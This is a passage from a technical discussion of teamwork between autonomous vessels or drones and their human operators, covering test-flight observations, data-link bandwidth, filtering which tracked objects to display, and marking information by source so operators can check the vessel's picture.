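| Vessel to operator | Detects that the operator is overloaded and offers to take back tasks | Detects no overload and offers nothing |

To try out the list, Lynch recorded drone test flights from a control room, one hour with three drones and one hour with a single drone. About 38% of the listed human-to-machine behaviours occurred at least once by the thesis's totals (the rows of its table add up to 36%), as did 24% of the machine-to-human behaviours. Of the 97 instances of machine-to-human behaviour, 94 were communication. For example, the drones acknowledged instructions, checked the operator's landing waypoints for mistakes and indicated which values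 to correct.

No backup behaviours or shared mental models appeared in either direction. Their absence is weak evidence about whether teams need them, because the flights were normal and no team member needed help. The drone software was also not built for some of the behaviours on the list. A fairer test would use a vessel and include a failure, such as an obstacle that only the operator knows about.

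The markers are more useful as a specification than as a score. A buyer can ask a supplier to demonstrate "Adds an uncharted hazard in time", and the demonstration fails if the planner can't accept the hazard. Counting behaviours could mislead, because software that sends 50 messages an hour would score well on communication even if the operator struggled to find the one about the boat.

### How much to share

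One possible aim is a single picture that both sides share in full. The main advantage is that nobody has to guess what the other side needs. An operator who can see everything may notice something no filter would have picked out, such as the cable between a tug and its barge.

The data link is one limit on what a vessel can send its operator. For example, four compressed video streams at 4 megabits per second each need about 16 megabits per second. Fifty object tracks, each sent as 100 bytes once a second, need about 0.04 megabits per second, or 1/400 as much. A vessel on a weak link could send all its tracks continuously and add a still image of any object that matters. A 100-kilobyte image takes less than a second to send at 1 megabit per second, and the operator can use it to check the label the vessel gave the object.

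The operator's attention is the other limit. With 30 tracks from each of six vessels, an operator would have 180 symbols to watch, most of them for harmless objects. A simple filter is to rerun the planner with one object removed at a time. If the planner no longer turns the vessel when the wooden boat is removed, the boat is the reason for the turn and should be shown on the screen. The filter fails when two boats lie side by side, because the planner still makes the turn when either one is removed, so both look irrelevant. The software would have to test nearby objects together, and it should also show uncertain objects close to the planned path.

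Another risk of a common picture is that information can return to its source and be mistaken for new evidence. Suppose the operator enters the ferry's turn from the traffic service's message, and the vessel sends back a chart showing the turn. A colleague who takes over may assume that the vessel detected signs of the turn itself, and so count the message twice. Marking every item with its source and time prevents this, as long as the software keeps the mark when it merges tracks.

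The same principle keeps the operator useful as a check on the vessel. Raw video, shore radar and the traffic service should stay available in their own form, next to the combined chart, so that the operator doesn't simply repeat the vessel's errors. When there is time, but not with only 15 seconds left, an operator could also look at the video before turning on the software's labels, which may counter the passive tendency that Madsen and colleagues observed.

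Selective exchange is the better default for a vessel and its operator. Each side should send, without waiting for a request, whatever would change the other's next action, and the rest should be available on demand. In the harbour, that means sending the boat, the planned turn, the ferry's intention and any new speed limit. The weak point is deciding what would change the other side's action, because the vessel doesn't have everything the operator knows. Until the ferry's turn is in the vessel's planner, for example, the software has no reason to report that the vessel is about to steer towards the pier. Sending every planned change of course or speed, even those the software rates as routine, covers that gap and adds only a few messages.
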